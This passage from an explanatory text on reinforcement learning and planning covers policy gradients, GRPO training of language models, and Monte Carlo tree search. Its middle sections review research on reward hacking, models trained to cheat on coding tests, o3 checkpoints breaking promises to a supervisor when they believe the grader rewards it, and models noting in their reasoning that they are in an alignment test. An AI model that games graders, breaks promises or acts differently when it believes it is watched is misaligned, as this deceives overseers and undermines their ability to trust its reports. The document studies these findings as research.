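If the robot also had equal preferences in the hall, the probability of walking rises to 0.71 as well, because the same return followed that action.

Every return in the delivery problem is at least 0, so a single update never makes the chosen action less likely. A trip the long way would have raised that route's probability to 0.65. Even a trip that ended at a locked door, with a return of 0.1, would have raised the short cut's probability slightly, to 0.52. The method still works because better actions get larger increases, and over many trips these differences determine which route becomes more likely.

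That direction can be wrong at first. A robot that walks and runs equally often averages 0.7 in the hall, so the short cut is worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. The long way is worth 0.6, so the average update initially favours it slightly. Once the robot walks on more than about 56% of its visits to the hall, the average update favours the short cut.

Subtracting a baseline from the return reduces the noise. With a baseline of 0.6, an on-time delivery counts as 0.3 and raises the short cut's probability from 0.5 to 0.57. A locked door counts as −0.5 and lowers it to 0.38, and a trip the long way leaves it unchanged. The baseline doesn't change the average direction of learning as long as it doesn't depend on the action. A constant added to every return pushes an action's probability up when the robot chooses that action and down when it chooses another, and these pushes cancel on average.

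Policy gradients are also useful when there are too many actions to compare. A robot that can steer at any angle would have to search for the angle with the highest Q-value, whereas a policy network can output an angle directly.

### Actor and critic

Actor-critic methods combine the two families. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned value function that judges the actor's choices. After each step, the critic calculates

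δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

and the actor uses δ in place of the whole return. A positive δ means that things went better than the critic expected.

With correct values of 0.74 for the start and 0.9 for the hall, δ is 0.16 if the door is open and −0.64 if it is locked. Reward shaping gave the same numbers with these values as potentials. The engineer has to supply the potentials in shaping, while a critic learns them from experience. The actor can learn from an open door as soon as the robot enters the hall, before the trip ends.

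The method's weakness is that the critic may be wrong. If it values the hall at only 0.5, an open door gives δ = −0.24, and the actor learns to avoid the short cut until the critic improves. Using the whole return avoids this bias but brings back the noise from the rest of the trip. Many methods therefore use a weighted mixture of the two.

### What remains after training

Once Q-learning has converged, the delivery robot has four numbers: 0.74 for the short cut, 0.6 for the long way, 0.9 for walking and 0.5 for running. To act, it looks up its current state and picks the action with the larger number. A robot trained by policy gradients has preferences or probabilities instead. When a problem would need too large a table, a neural network takes a description of the situation and outputs values or action probabilities.

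Neither robot needs a list of outcome utilities. The 0.6 in the Q-table matches the client's utility for "late" only because the long way always ends late. The table has no entry for "early" or "broken", and the 0.5 for running doesn't show that running is an even gamble between them. The robots also don't need a model of the world. The value of 0.74 combines the chance that the door is open with the rewards in each case, and many other chances and rewards would give the same number. Some reinforcement learners do build a model and plan with it, but Q-learning and policy gradients work without one.

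This makes it harder to change the robot's goal. If the utility of "late" rises to 0.8, editing that one number isn't enough, because the Q-learning robot has to experience the new reward. With a step size of 0.5, two trips the long way would raise that route's value from 0.6 to 0.7 and then to 0.75, just above the short cut's 0.74. But the robot takes the long way only when it experiments. If it takes the long way on 5% of trips, and the short cut's value stays the same, it will need about 40 trips on average to switch routes.

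The robot uses the reward when it updates its table or policy. In Murphy's step-by-step listings of Q-learning, REINFORCE and a basic actor-critic method, the reward appears only in the calculations for an update. The line that selects an action uses only the current values or policy. If the engineer stops the updates and disconnects the reward sensor, the robot behaves as before.

If the updates continue, a faulty sensor can change what the robot does later. Suppose the sensor reads 1 after a trip the long way. The value of that route rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the robot starts to choose it. Everitt and Hutter's reward agent, by contrast, chose to alter its sensor because it predicted that doing so would raise the readings. Q-learning makes no such prediction when it selects an action. Whether a large network trained on reward could come to pursue reward is a separate question.

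"Maximising reward" can therefore describe what the training procedure does to a policy, without implying that the finished policy calculates or receives any reward. Training also doesn't always reach the maximum, as with the robot that never tried the short cut and ended up with a reward of 0.6.

### Training language models on checkable answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For reinforcement learning, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the network that gives each possible token a probability. The reward is usually 0 until the answer is complete.

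In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answer. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) calls this method a standard component of language-model training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes using algebra software to compare mathematical answers with a reference answer, and running code against tests. *The Past Is Not Past* (2026) also mentions rewards based on how well a system ranks search results.

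*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a network that had already learned to predict text. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. Neither part depended on whether the reasoning was sound, so a correct answer reached through a mistake received the same reward as one reached through a valid argument.

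What training updated was the policy network, using a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Training a critic alongside a large language model roughly doubles the time and memory needed, so GRPO estimates the baseline from a group of answers instead. For each question, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. The advantage of answer i was

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards.

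Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0, ignoring the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is about 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 get the same reward, there is nothing to learn from comparing them, and *Olmo 3* describes removing such groups from training. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the policy and penalises the policy for moving too far from a reference copy of the network. DeepSeek replaced this copy with the latest version every 400 steps.

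DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, and the model gave multiple answers to each question, more than five million in total. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not given it examples of this during the reinforcement learning. It is less clear how much of this behaviour was new. Murphy reports a general consensus that the original network had already learned from text containing such reasoning, and that reinforcement learning amplified this existing behaviour.

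DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to score reasoning tasks because it had found that long training with one leads to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing what the designers want. For the final DeepSeek-R1 model, it used a reward learned from preferences to score responses to general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning. It also added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

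The reward that matches the designer's goal most closely isn't always the best one to train on. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes training a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. Training raised the proportion of answers that exactly matched the reference from 0.092 to between 0.271 and 0.307, depending on the reward. Rewarding only exact matches gave the worst results, even when measured by exact matches, and rewards that gave partial credit did better. This may be because partial credit produces more differences in reward within each group of answers, and GRPO learns only from those differences. The experiments didn't establish this, and they covered one model, one set of training questions and three random seeds.

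GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a mistake in the last line of a proof penalises all the good steps before it. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by bringing back the critic. The model starts from a partly written proof and writes several continuations of up to 10,000 tokens each. The critic, which is the same network with a different prompt, estimates each continuation's probability of success. The policy then learns from the difference between each estimate and their average, often without finishing the proofs. The method relies on the critic for a problem only after the critic's earlier estimates for that problem have been accurate and the model has solved it at least once.

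Wen and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 60 olympiad-level problems. Their method exceeded GRPO's best score of 18.5% using 2.5 times less computation to generate text, and later reached 20.6%. Many of the method's updates use the critic's prediction of a reward instead of an actual reward. These predictions still depend on rewards from proofs the model finished, and the model still completes proofs for about a quarter of the problems on which the method relies on the critic, partly to check the critic's accuracy.

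When someone later asks a question of a model trained in any of these ways, there is usually no reference answer to check against, and the network receives no reward as it writes its reply. A coding assistant may still run tests on its own program. The results become part of the text the network reads before writing the next token, but they don't change its weights unless a developer uses them for further training.

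## Whether an agent trained on reward pursues reward

After training, a policy acts without receiving any reward. It could still aim at reward, meaning it would give up what its designers wanted in order to get a higher score. AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether training on reward tends to produce such systems, and recent experiments on large language models have given them better evidence.

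### Optimised for and optimising for

In *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), Vladimir Mikulik gives the example of a bottle cap. Its makers may have optimised it heavily for some purpose, but the cap itself doesn't optimise for anything. Humans, whom evolution selected for replication, do have goals, such as starting a family or leaving a legacy, but these goals only correlate with replication. Mikulik remarks that if people cared about replication itself, donating sperm or eggs would be far more popular. Knowing what a system was optimised for therefore isn't enough to determine whether it has goals, or what they are.

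Mikulik applies this to reinforcement learning. A policy chooses its actions without access to the reward, so it can at best contain a proxy for the reward, which can differ from the reward itself.

Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching the exit of each maze, and every exit in the training mazes is a red door. Its developers then freeze the policy and test it in mazes with blue exits and other objects that are red. The agent might still find the exits, or it might walk into walls. It might also navigate skilfully to a red object in every maze and ignore the exit.

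An agent that goes to exits and an agent that goes to red things get the same reward in every training maze, so training can't favour one over the other. If one training maze in 100 had a blue exit and a red object elsewhere, the agent that goes to exits would get an average reward of 1, and the agent that goes to red things would get 0.99. Training would then favour going to exits, but only because of 1% of the mazes.

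Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal there. In the best-known experiment, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite this as a case of correct behaviour with the wrong cause. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. It is weak evidence about systems that know what a reward is, because the CoinRun agent had probably learned nothing about rewards or graders.

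"Risks from Learned Optimization" introduced terms for these cases. A base optimiser, such as a training algorithm, searches for a system that does well on a base objective. If the resulting system pursues goals of its own, it is a mesa-optimiser, and its goal is the mesa-objective. In the maze, the base objective is to reach exits and the mesa-objective might be to reach red things. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what people want. Inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective, which even a perfect reward would not guarantee.

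### Turner's two claims

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) claims that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. An agent counts as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Turner also claims that reward is not a kind of utility function.

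Turner supports the claim about what agents value with a thought experiment in which someone trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising trash and grabbing it. The AI might later learn what the button does and could then press it itself, but it has never been rewarded for acting on thoughts about the button, so training hasn't strengthened that tendency. If the AI already aims to get trash into bins, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the AI to press buttons and ignore trash.

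This seems to contradict the guarantee that Q-learning converges to the optimal values, which holds only if the robot keeps trying every action. Suppose the delivery robot's table has an entry for altering its reward sensor to read 1. With a step size of 0.5, the entry rises to 0.5 after one try and 0.75 after two, above the short cut's 0.74. The robot then alters the sensor on almost every trip, so it meets Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, although its program contains no model of the sensor. Turner replies that a real agent that kept trying every action would quickly destroy itself, so such theorems have little relevance to capable agents in the real world.

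A utility function gives a number to every outcome, even those that never happen, whereas a reward affects an agent only when the agent receives it, by changing the network. For example, the reward of 0.9 for arriving on time had no effect on the delivery robot that never tried the short cut. A planner that knew the odds would have used the same 0.9 to choose its route on the first trip.

Turner concludes that designers should choose rewards for the behaviour those rewards reinforce, rather than to express what they want. Chris van Merwijk, who developed the idea of mesa-optimisation with Mikulik, replied in the comments on Turner's essay that this is partly a dispute about words. One can call reward an objective and still hold that it affects behaviour only through reinforcement.

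Some of the confusion arises because "goal" can mean either a target state or a success metric. A target state is a state of the world that an agent acts to bring about, such as having an ice cream. A success metric is the quantity used to score such states during learning, such as the reward signal that follows eating the ice cream. An agent typically acquires its target states by optimising a success metric. In the maze, reward is the success metric, while reaching a red object may be the agent's target state.

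This distinction matters most for agents that continue to learn while they work. Such an agent has to weigh pursuing its current target states against trying something new that might bring more reward, and it needs a common measure to compare the two. A frozen network doesn't face this trade-off because it has stopped learning. But even in an agent that is still learning, the learning algorithm can use reward without reward becoming a target state.

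### The argument from selection

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Turner that training selects policies for high reward. If a system understands the world well, it will tend to earn more reward by choosing whatever actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Over time, training should therefore favour policies that seek reward.

Turner had anticipated this argument in the essay. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches the exit, an agent that aims at reward gets no more of it than one that aims at the exit. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness.

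Christiano answered that the tie depends on the reward matching the task perfectly, which he considered an extremely strong condition. Suppose the client rates each delivery, and on 5% of trips the rating depends only on whether the robot leaves the parcel in view of a camera. A robot that always delivers to the desk, out of the camera's view, gets 1 on the other 95% of trips and averages 0.95. A robot that works out what the client will rate highly averages 1. Lukas Finnveden similarly argued that an AI trained on human feedback may almost always do slightly better by considering which action the human will rate highest.

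This advantage doesn't guarantee that training will produce a reward-seeker. The robot could get the same average by also learning to leave parcels in view on those trips, without representing ratings. Steve Byrnes, another participant, pointed out that details of the training method can favour one policy even if another earns slightly more. He also argued that an agent that already cares about the task and understands its situation might avoid experiences that would change what it cares about.

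Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of motivation that could do about equally well in training:

- aiming at reward or something closely connected to it, such as being deployed;
- aiming at a long-term result and doing well in training as a means to it;
- having a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce the rewarded behaviour.

Which goal emerges then depends on what is easiest to learn. Reward has an advantage because it is a single goal that applies to every task. Turner had conceded a version of this point. If an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, both tasks may strengthen thoughts about reward, while only the mazes strengthen thoughts about exits. This describes how language models are trained better than it describes training an agent to play one game. Redwood Research still considers it far from certain that AIs will aim at reward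 or anything close to it.

### Agents that predict reward

In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay is about policy-gradient methods that don't use a model, such as REINFORCE. But an agent that compares plans using a learned reward predictor has predicted reward as an explicit goal, because it uses that prediction every time it acts, as Everitt and Hutter's reward agent does.

Turner had suggested that an intelligent agent might avoid a large reward to protect its current values. The commenter jacob_cannell replied that an agent able to predict how a reward would change it could also predict the reward itself, and would pursue it. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a program that plans with a learned model, would do this, but he was not reporting a test result.

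Even for planners, it isn't obvious what "pursuing reward" means, because the predictor is also trained. Suppose the delivery robot learns to predict its sensor's readings from 1,000 trips on which the sensor worked. The readings matched the deliveries every time, so the predictor may have learned to track either the parcel or the sensor. If it tracks the parcel, it predicts 0.1 for altering the sensor and arriving very late, so the robot takes the short cut. If it tracks the sensor, it predicts 1 for the same plan, so the robot alters the sensor. The robot maximises predicted reward in both cases. This is the same kind of ambiguity as the one between exits and red things, but it is in the predictor rather than the policy.

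### Learning to cheat and aiming at the grader

Unlike the maze agent, language models have usually been trained on text about tests, graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so they could learn to pursue high scores from whatever grades their work. But a model that gets high scores by cheating may have learned to cheat without having high scores as a goal.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that rewarded some forms of cheating. On a separate set of tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. Versions of the model that had first learned a written constitution, including a rule against gaming evaluations, also learned to cheat. But on short text tasks unlike the training tasks, these versions still cheated less than gpt-oss-20b. Training could have strengthened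 particular ways of cheating without giving any of the models a general aim to please graders.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes two small models that graded their own work. When the grades determined their reward, the models gave themselves inflated grades without becoming more accurate. Ordinary reinforcement would make high grades more common even if the models had no aim of getting reward, because giving a high grade was an action that led to reward.

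A better test is to change what a model believes its grader wants and see whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, did this in three steps:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one coding style and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite style.
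2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used a given style.

If R is the proportion of programs in style f, the measure is

R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f).

If the first copy uses single quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents have to include both parties because, in early tests, models given only one party's preference inferred that the others shared it. The documents never describe how AI systems behave, so the models have no described behaviour to imitate.

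The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the user-pleasing model slightly favouring the grader.

They then tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps between these three changed much less, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

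The researchers also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The documents said that the grader and OpenAI's leadership rewarded different things, with one rewarding completed tasks and the other rewarding honesty. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
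|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Learned habits alone don't easily explain the late checkpoint's results, because both copies came from the same network, faced the same task, and differed only in the documents they had been given.

Højmark's team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they cheated. For one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. The documents didn't mention the cheating methods the models had learned, so the gpt-oss-120b model in particular seems to have learned something broader than a few tricks.

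The evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. Training on fictional documents may also change more than a model's beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean that it doesn't seek reward or that the method failed.

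### What the models write about grading

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied o3's written reasoning during the same training run. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), they use "metagaming" for reasoning about grading, reward or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming in general also increased on capability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since metagaming also became more common in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

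Safety training had mixed effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released model, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in one test, hardly changed in another (62.1% to 58.3%) and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a third. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether, in the first test, the model stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing about it. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns.

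A model can think about a grader without doing what the grader rewards. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the prompt asks for an odd or even number but hints that the other kind will earn a reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released model. It also followed hints labelled "score" or "grade", but not hints labelled "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't responding to just any conspicuous text. It still followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned.

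Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that the representation helped produce the behaviour.

None of this establishes why a model tries to please its grader. It might treat approval as an end in itself (terminal reward-seeking) or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals (instrumental reward-seeking). *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by members of the same team, says that current reward-seeking is probably closer to terminal, but that the team's results fit both. It suggests testing this by changing a model's beliefs about whether graders have power over its long-term goals. A model that seeks reward only as a means should care less about graders it believes lack that power.

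### Which claims survive

Mikulik claims only that the reward used in training doesn't determine what goal, if any, the trained system has, and this holds for all these systems. Turner's claim about what agents value holds only in a weaker form. An agent trained by policy gradients doesn't have to pursue reward, and a small network trained on one game probably doesn't. But planners that choose actions by predicted reward do pursue it, and a learner that keeps trying every action can end up behaving as if it pursued reward.

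We can no longer safely assume that language models given long and varied reinforcement learning won't aim at reward. The o3 results don't quite refute Turner, who denied only that reward would be an agent's primary value. A model can adopt its grader's favourite quotation marks and still value other things more. The broken promises are harder to reconcile with his claim, because in those cases the late checkpoint usually put what it believed the grader wanted ahead of honesty.

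Turner's other claim correctly describes how reward affects a policy-gradient learner, which responds only to rewards it has received. It doesn't hold for a planner whose program uses the reward function to score predicted futures, because the total reward then serves as a utility function on histories. Designers can also use expected return to compare two finished policies, even if neither policy represents reward.

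## How a planner chooses actions from predicted outcomes

The delivery robot that does its calculations before each trip is a planner. Each time it acts, its program uses the client's utilities to score predicted outcomes, so it can value the short cut without trying it. In larger problems, a planner can't evaluate every outcome, so it must replace parts of the calculation with estimates.

### Full look-ahead

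Working backwards through the delivery problem required two rules. A situation where the robot chooses is worth as much as its best action, while one where the outcome depends on chance is worth the average of what may follow. In chess the opponent also chooses, and the usual rule, minimax, assumes that the opponent will pick the move that is worst for the program.

These rules give the right answer if the program can follow every line of play to its end. With w moves available at each turn, there are wᵈ lines of d moves. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) gives w as about 35 for the middle of a chess game and about 200 for Go. Looking four moves ahead therefore requires examining about 1.5 million lines in chess and 1.6 billion in Go, and an average game lasts far longer than four moves. Chess has an estimated 10⁴⁷ positions, so a computer that examined one every nanosecond would need about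 3 × 10³⁰ years to examine them all.

Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip some of this work without changing the answer. Suppose one move guarantees a draw, and the program finds that a second move allows a reply that wins for the opponent. It doesn't need to examine the other replies to the second move, because that move is already worse. With ten moves per turn and a depth of six, full minimax examines a million final positions, while alpha-beta examines as few as 1,999 if it happens to look at the best moves first. In that case, the program can search roughly twice as deep in the same time, but the work still grows exponentially with depth.

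### Depth limits and evaluations

Chess programs therefore stop after a certain number of moves and use evaluations of unfinished positions in place of the utilities of finished games. The classic evaluation is a weighted sum,

h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + cₙfₙ(s),

where each f measures a feature of position s, such as the balance of pieces or the safety of the king, and each c is the weight of that feature.

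Suppose the delivery robot can look only one step ahead, so that it sees the hall but not what it could do there. It then needs to assign the hall a value. It will take the short cut if that value is above 0.725 and the long way if it is below. Its choice now depends on this value as well as on the client's utilities.

The evaluation can also go out of date. Suppose an engineer fixes it at 0.9, the hall's correct value, and the client later lowers the utility of "on time" from 0.9 to 0.65. The short cut is now worth 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.54, so the robot should go the long way. A planner that looks ahead to the end will switch, but one that stops at the hall still uses 0.9 and takes the short cut, even though the new utility is in its memory.

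Errors in the evaluations don't average out, because the program picks the move with the highest evaluation. If several moves are all worth 0.5 and each evaluation is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, the higher of two evaluations averages 0.55, and the highest of ten is almost always 0.6. In theory, a deeper search can make such errors worse, though Plaat notes that this seldom happens in practice.

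In chess, counting the pieces is a quick and fairly informative way to evaluate a position, but Go has no equally convenient measure. Early Go programs estimated how much territory each side controlled, which was slow. They also considered only a few likely moves at each turn, so they missed many good ones.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Another way to evaluate a position is to finish the game at random, many times, and average the results. In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote a Go program that did this. It needed no knowledge of Go beyond the rules, and it played better than chance but not well. In 2006 Rémi Coulom combined random games of this kind with a growing tree of positions and introduced Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. As Plaat describes it, the program repeats four steps, typically between 1,000 and 10,000 times per move:

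1. Selection: starting from the current position, follow the tree downwards, using a rule to choose a move at each position, until reaching a position with moves the tree doesn't yet contain.
2. Expansion: add one of those moves to the tree.
3. Simulation: play on from there to the end of the game, originally with random moves. This is called a playout.
4. Backing up: return along the path to the root, add one to the visit count of every position on it, and update each position's record of wins.

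The best-known selection rule is UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. At each position, it picks the move j with the highest value of

wⱼ / nⱼ + C √(ln n / nⱼ),

where wⱼ is the number of wins in simulations that went through move j, nⱼ is the number of those simulations, n is the number of visits to the position where the program is choosing, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant C sets how much the program explores. The first term is the win rate so far. The second is a bonus for moves with few visits, and it grows slowly while the program tries other moves.

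The bonus protects the search from early bad luck. Plaat compares two slot machines. One pays $10 with probability 0.1, and the other pays $1,000 with probability 0.002. The second is worth twice as much per play ($2 against $1), but it has a 90% chance of paying nothing in the first 50 plays. A player who went by results alone would probably give it up.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, because a move collects many visits only if it keeps doing well. The move with the highest win rate might have been lucky in just three simulations.

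### The delivery problem by simulation

For the delivery robot, the planner uses the average utility of the simulated trips instead of the win rate. In its model, the door opens 80% of the time. The tree doesn't yet contain the choices in the hall, so at first the simulated robot walks or runs there at random. As with the untrained policy-gradient learner, these random choices make the hall worth 0.7 and the short cut 0.58, so the long way looks better at 0.6.

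A planner that only averaged random trips would never correct this. More trips would make the 0.58 estimate more precise, but it would still be the value of taking the short cut and then acting at random.

In MCTS, the tree soon includes the hall, and the selection rule applies there too. Suppose the simulated robot has walked four times, with an average of 0.9, and run four times, breaking two parcels, with an average of 0.5. With C = 1, walking scores 0.9 + √(ln 8 / 4) ≈ 1.62 and running scores 1.22, so the robot walks on the next visit. It walks on 11 visits in a row. By then the bonus for running has grown enough that the robot tries running again.

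| Simulated visits to the hall | Share that walked | Estimate for the hall | Estimate for the short cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 19 | 79% | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The last column assumes that the simulated door is open exactly 80% of the time. The short cut's estimate overtakes the long way's after ten visits to the hall and keeps rising towards 0.74. The policy-gradient learner changed its preference in the same way, but it learned by breaking real parcels.

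The first estimates favoured the wrong route, so the search has to keep trying the short cut even while it looks worse, and the exploration bonus ensures that it does. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that with UCT the estimates eventually converge to the minimax value, but a real search stops long before then. It typically fails by choosing a move that looks strong but loses to one precise sequence of replies. If the early simulations miss that sequence, the search may run out of time before finding it.

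### AlphaZero's selection rule

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go that trained by playing against itself, uses a neural network in two of the steps. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and this estimate replaces the playout. The network also gives each move a prior probability, which is its guess at how often a good search would choose that move. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, write the selection rule as choosing the action a with the highest value of

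Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √N / (1 + n(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the average value the search has found so far for taking a in state s, π(a | s) is the prior, n(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a from s, and N is the total number of tries from s over all actions. The constant c sets the weight of exploration.

Suppose a network gives the short cut a prior of 0.7 and the long way 0.3. After ten simulations, the search has tried the short cut 4 times, with an average value of 0.58, and the long way 6 times, with an average of 0.6. With c = 1, the scores are

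- short cut: 0.58 + 0.7 × √10 / 5 ≈ 1.02
- long way: 0.6 + 0.3 × √10 / 7 ≈ 0.74

The search tries the short cut next, although its average is lower, because the network gives it a higher prior probability and the search has tried it too few times relative to that prior. If neither average changed, the search would take the short cut ten times in a row before returning to the long way. In practice, those ten simulations would explore the hall and show that walking is better, which would raise the short cut's average.

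The prior lets the search skip most of the tree. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that in chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish, a leading program based on alpha-beta search, examined about 70 million. However, the search may take a long time to first try a good move that has a very low prior.

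### What the visit counts optimise

The rule looks arbitrary, and its designers did put it together by hand. Grill and colleagues found that it approximately solves a standard optimisation problem. Let y be a policy, a set of probabilities for the actions available in the current state. The problem is to find the y that maximises

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π, y), with λ = c√N / (|A| + N),

where |A| is the number of actions. The first term is the expected value of following y. The second is a penalty for leaving the prior π, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π, y) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / y(a)), which is zero when the two policies are the same.

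Each action's share of the search's visits tracks the solution to this problem. In the example above, the solution gives the short cut a probability of 68%. Its share of visits so far is 5/12, or 42%, counting the one extra visit per action that Grill and colleagues add to avoid dividing by zero. The selection rule always picks an action whose share is no higher than its probability in the solution, and here it picks the short cut.

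*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) describes the same result differently. Each visit to an action shrinks its bonus, so always choosing the action with the highest score tends to equalize the scores. If we ignore the 1 in the denominator, the solution is the policy that makes all the scores equal.

The weight λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so a longer search relies less on the network's prior and more on the values it has found. Suppose the prior wrongly gives the short cut only 30%, while the search has correctly valued the short cut at 0.74 and the other route at 0.6. The solution gives the short cut 43% after 10 simulations, 85% after 1,000 and 98% after 100,000.

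The order of the two policies in the divergence affects how quickly worse actions lose probability. Many reinforcement learning methods use KL(y, π) as the penalty, with the new policy first, and the solution is then proportional to π(a) exp(Q(a) / λ). The probability of a worse action falls exponentially as λ shrinks. AlphaZero's rule corresponds to KL(π, y), with the prior first. This penalty grows without limit as y(a) approaches zero for any action the prior allows, so worse actions lose probability more slowly. In the example with the wrong prior, the long way still gets 15% after 1,000 simulations, whereas KL(y, π) would give it about 3%.

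Visit counts approximate the solution poorly with few simulations. Visit counts from five simulations can't represent a probability of 68%, and a discovery on the last simulation hardly changes them. Grill and colleagues therefore calculated the solution exactly and used it for acting, searching and training. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the exact solution did much better than visit counts with 5 simulations per move, and the two methods performed about equally with 24 or more.

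Frankston and Howard use the exact solution at every position in the tree, working from the ends back to the root. In their example, which resembles the delivery problem, going left ends the game with a reward of 1, while going right leads to a second choice between −3 and 2. The right-hand branch is worth −0.5 on average under random play, so a planner that used this average would go left. After about 1,000 simulations, their method estimates the branch's value at 1.98 and goes right with 98% probability.

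There is a family resemblance here to learning from reward. GRPO has a similar penalty for leaving a reference network, but it changes the network's weights for good, whereas AlphaZero's search improves on the network for one position at a time. (During AlphaZero's training, the network also learned to imitate the results of the search.)

### Planning with a learned model

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, which moves are legal and when the game is over. A robot in a real building has no such rulebook. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, a program that learns a model from experience and runs MCTS inside it. The model has three parts:

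- a representation function, which turns recent observations into a list of numbers called the hidden state;
- a dynamics function, which takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state;
- a prediction function, which takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value.

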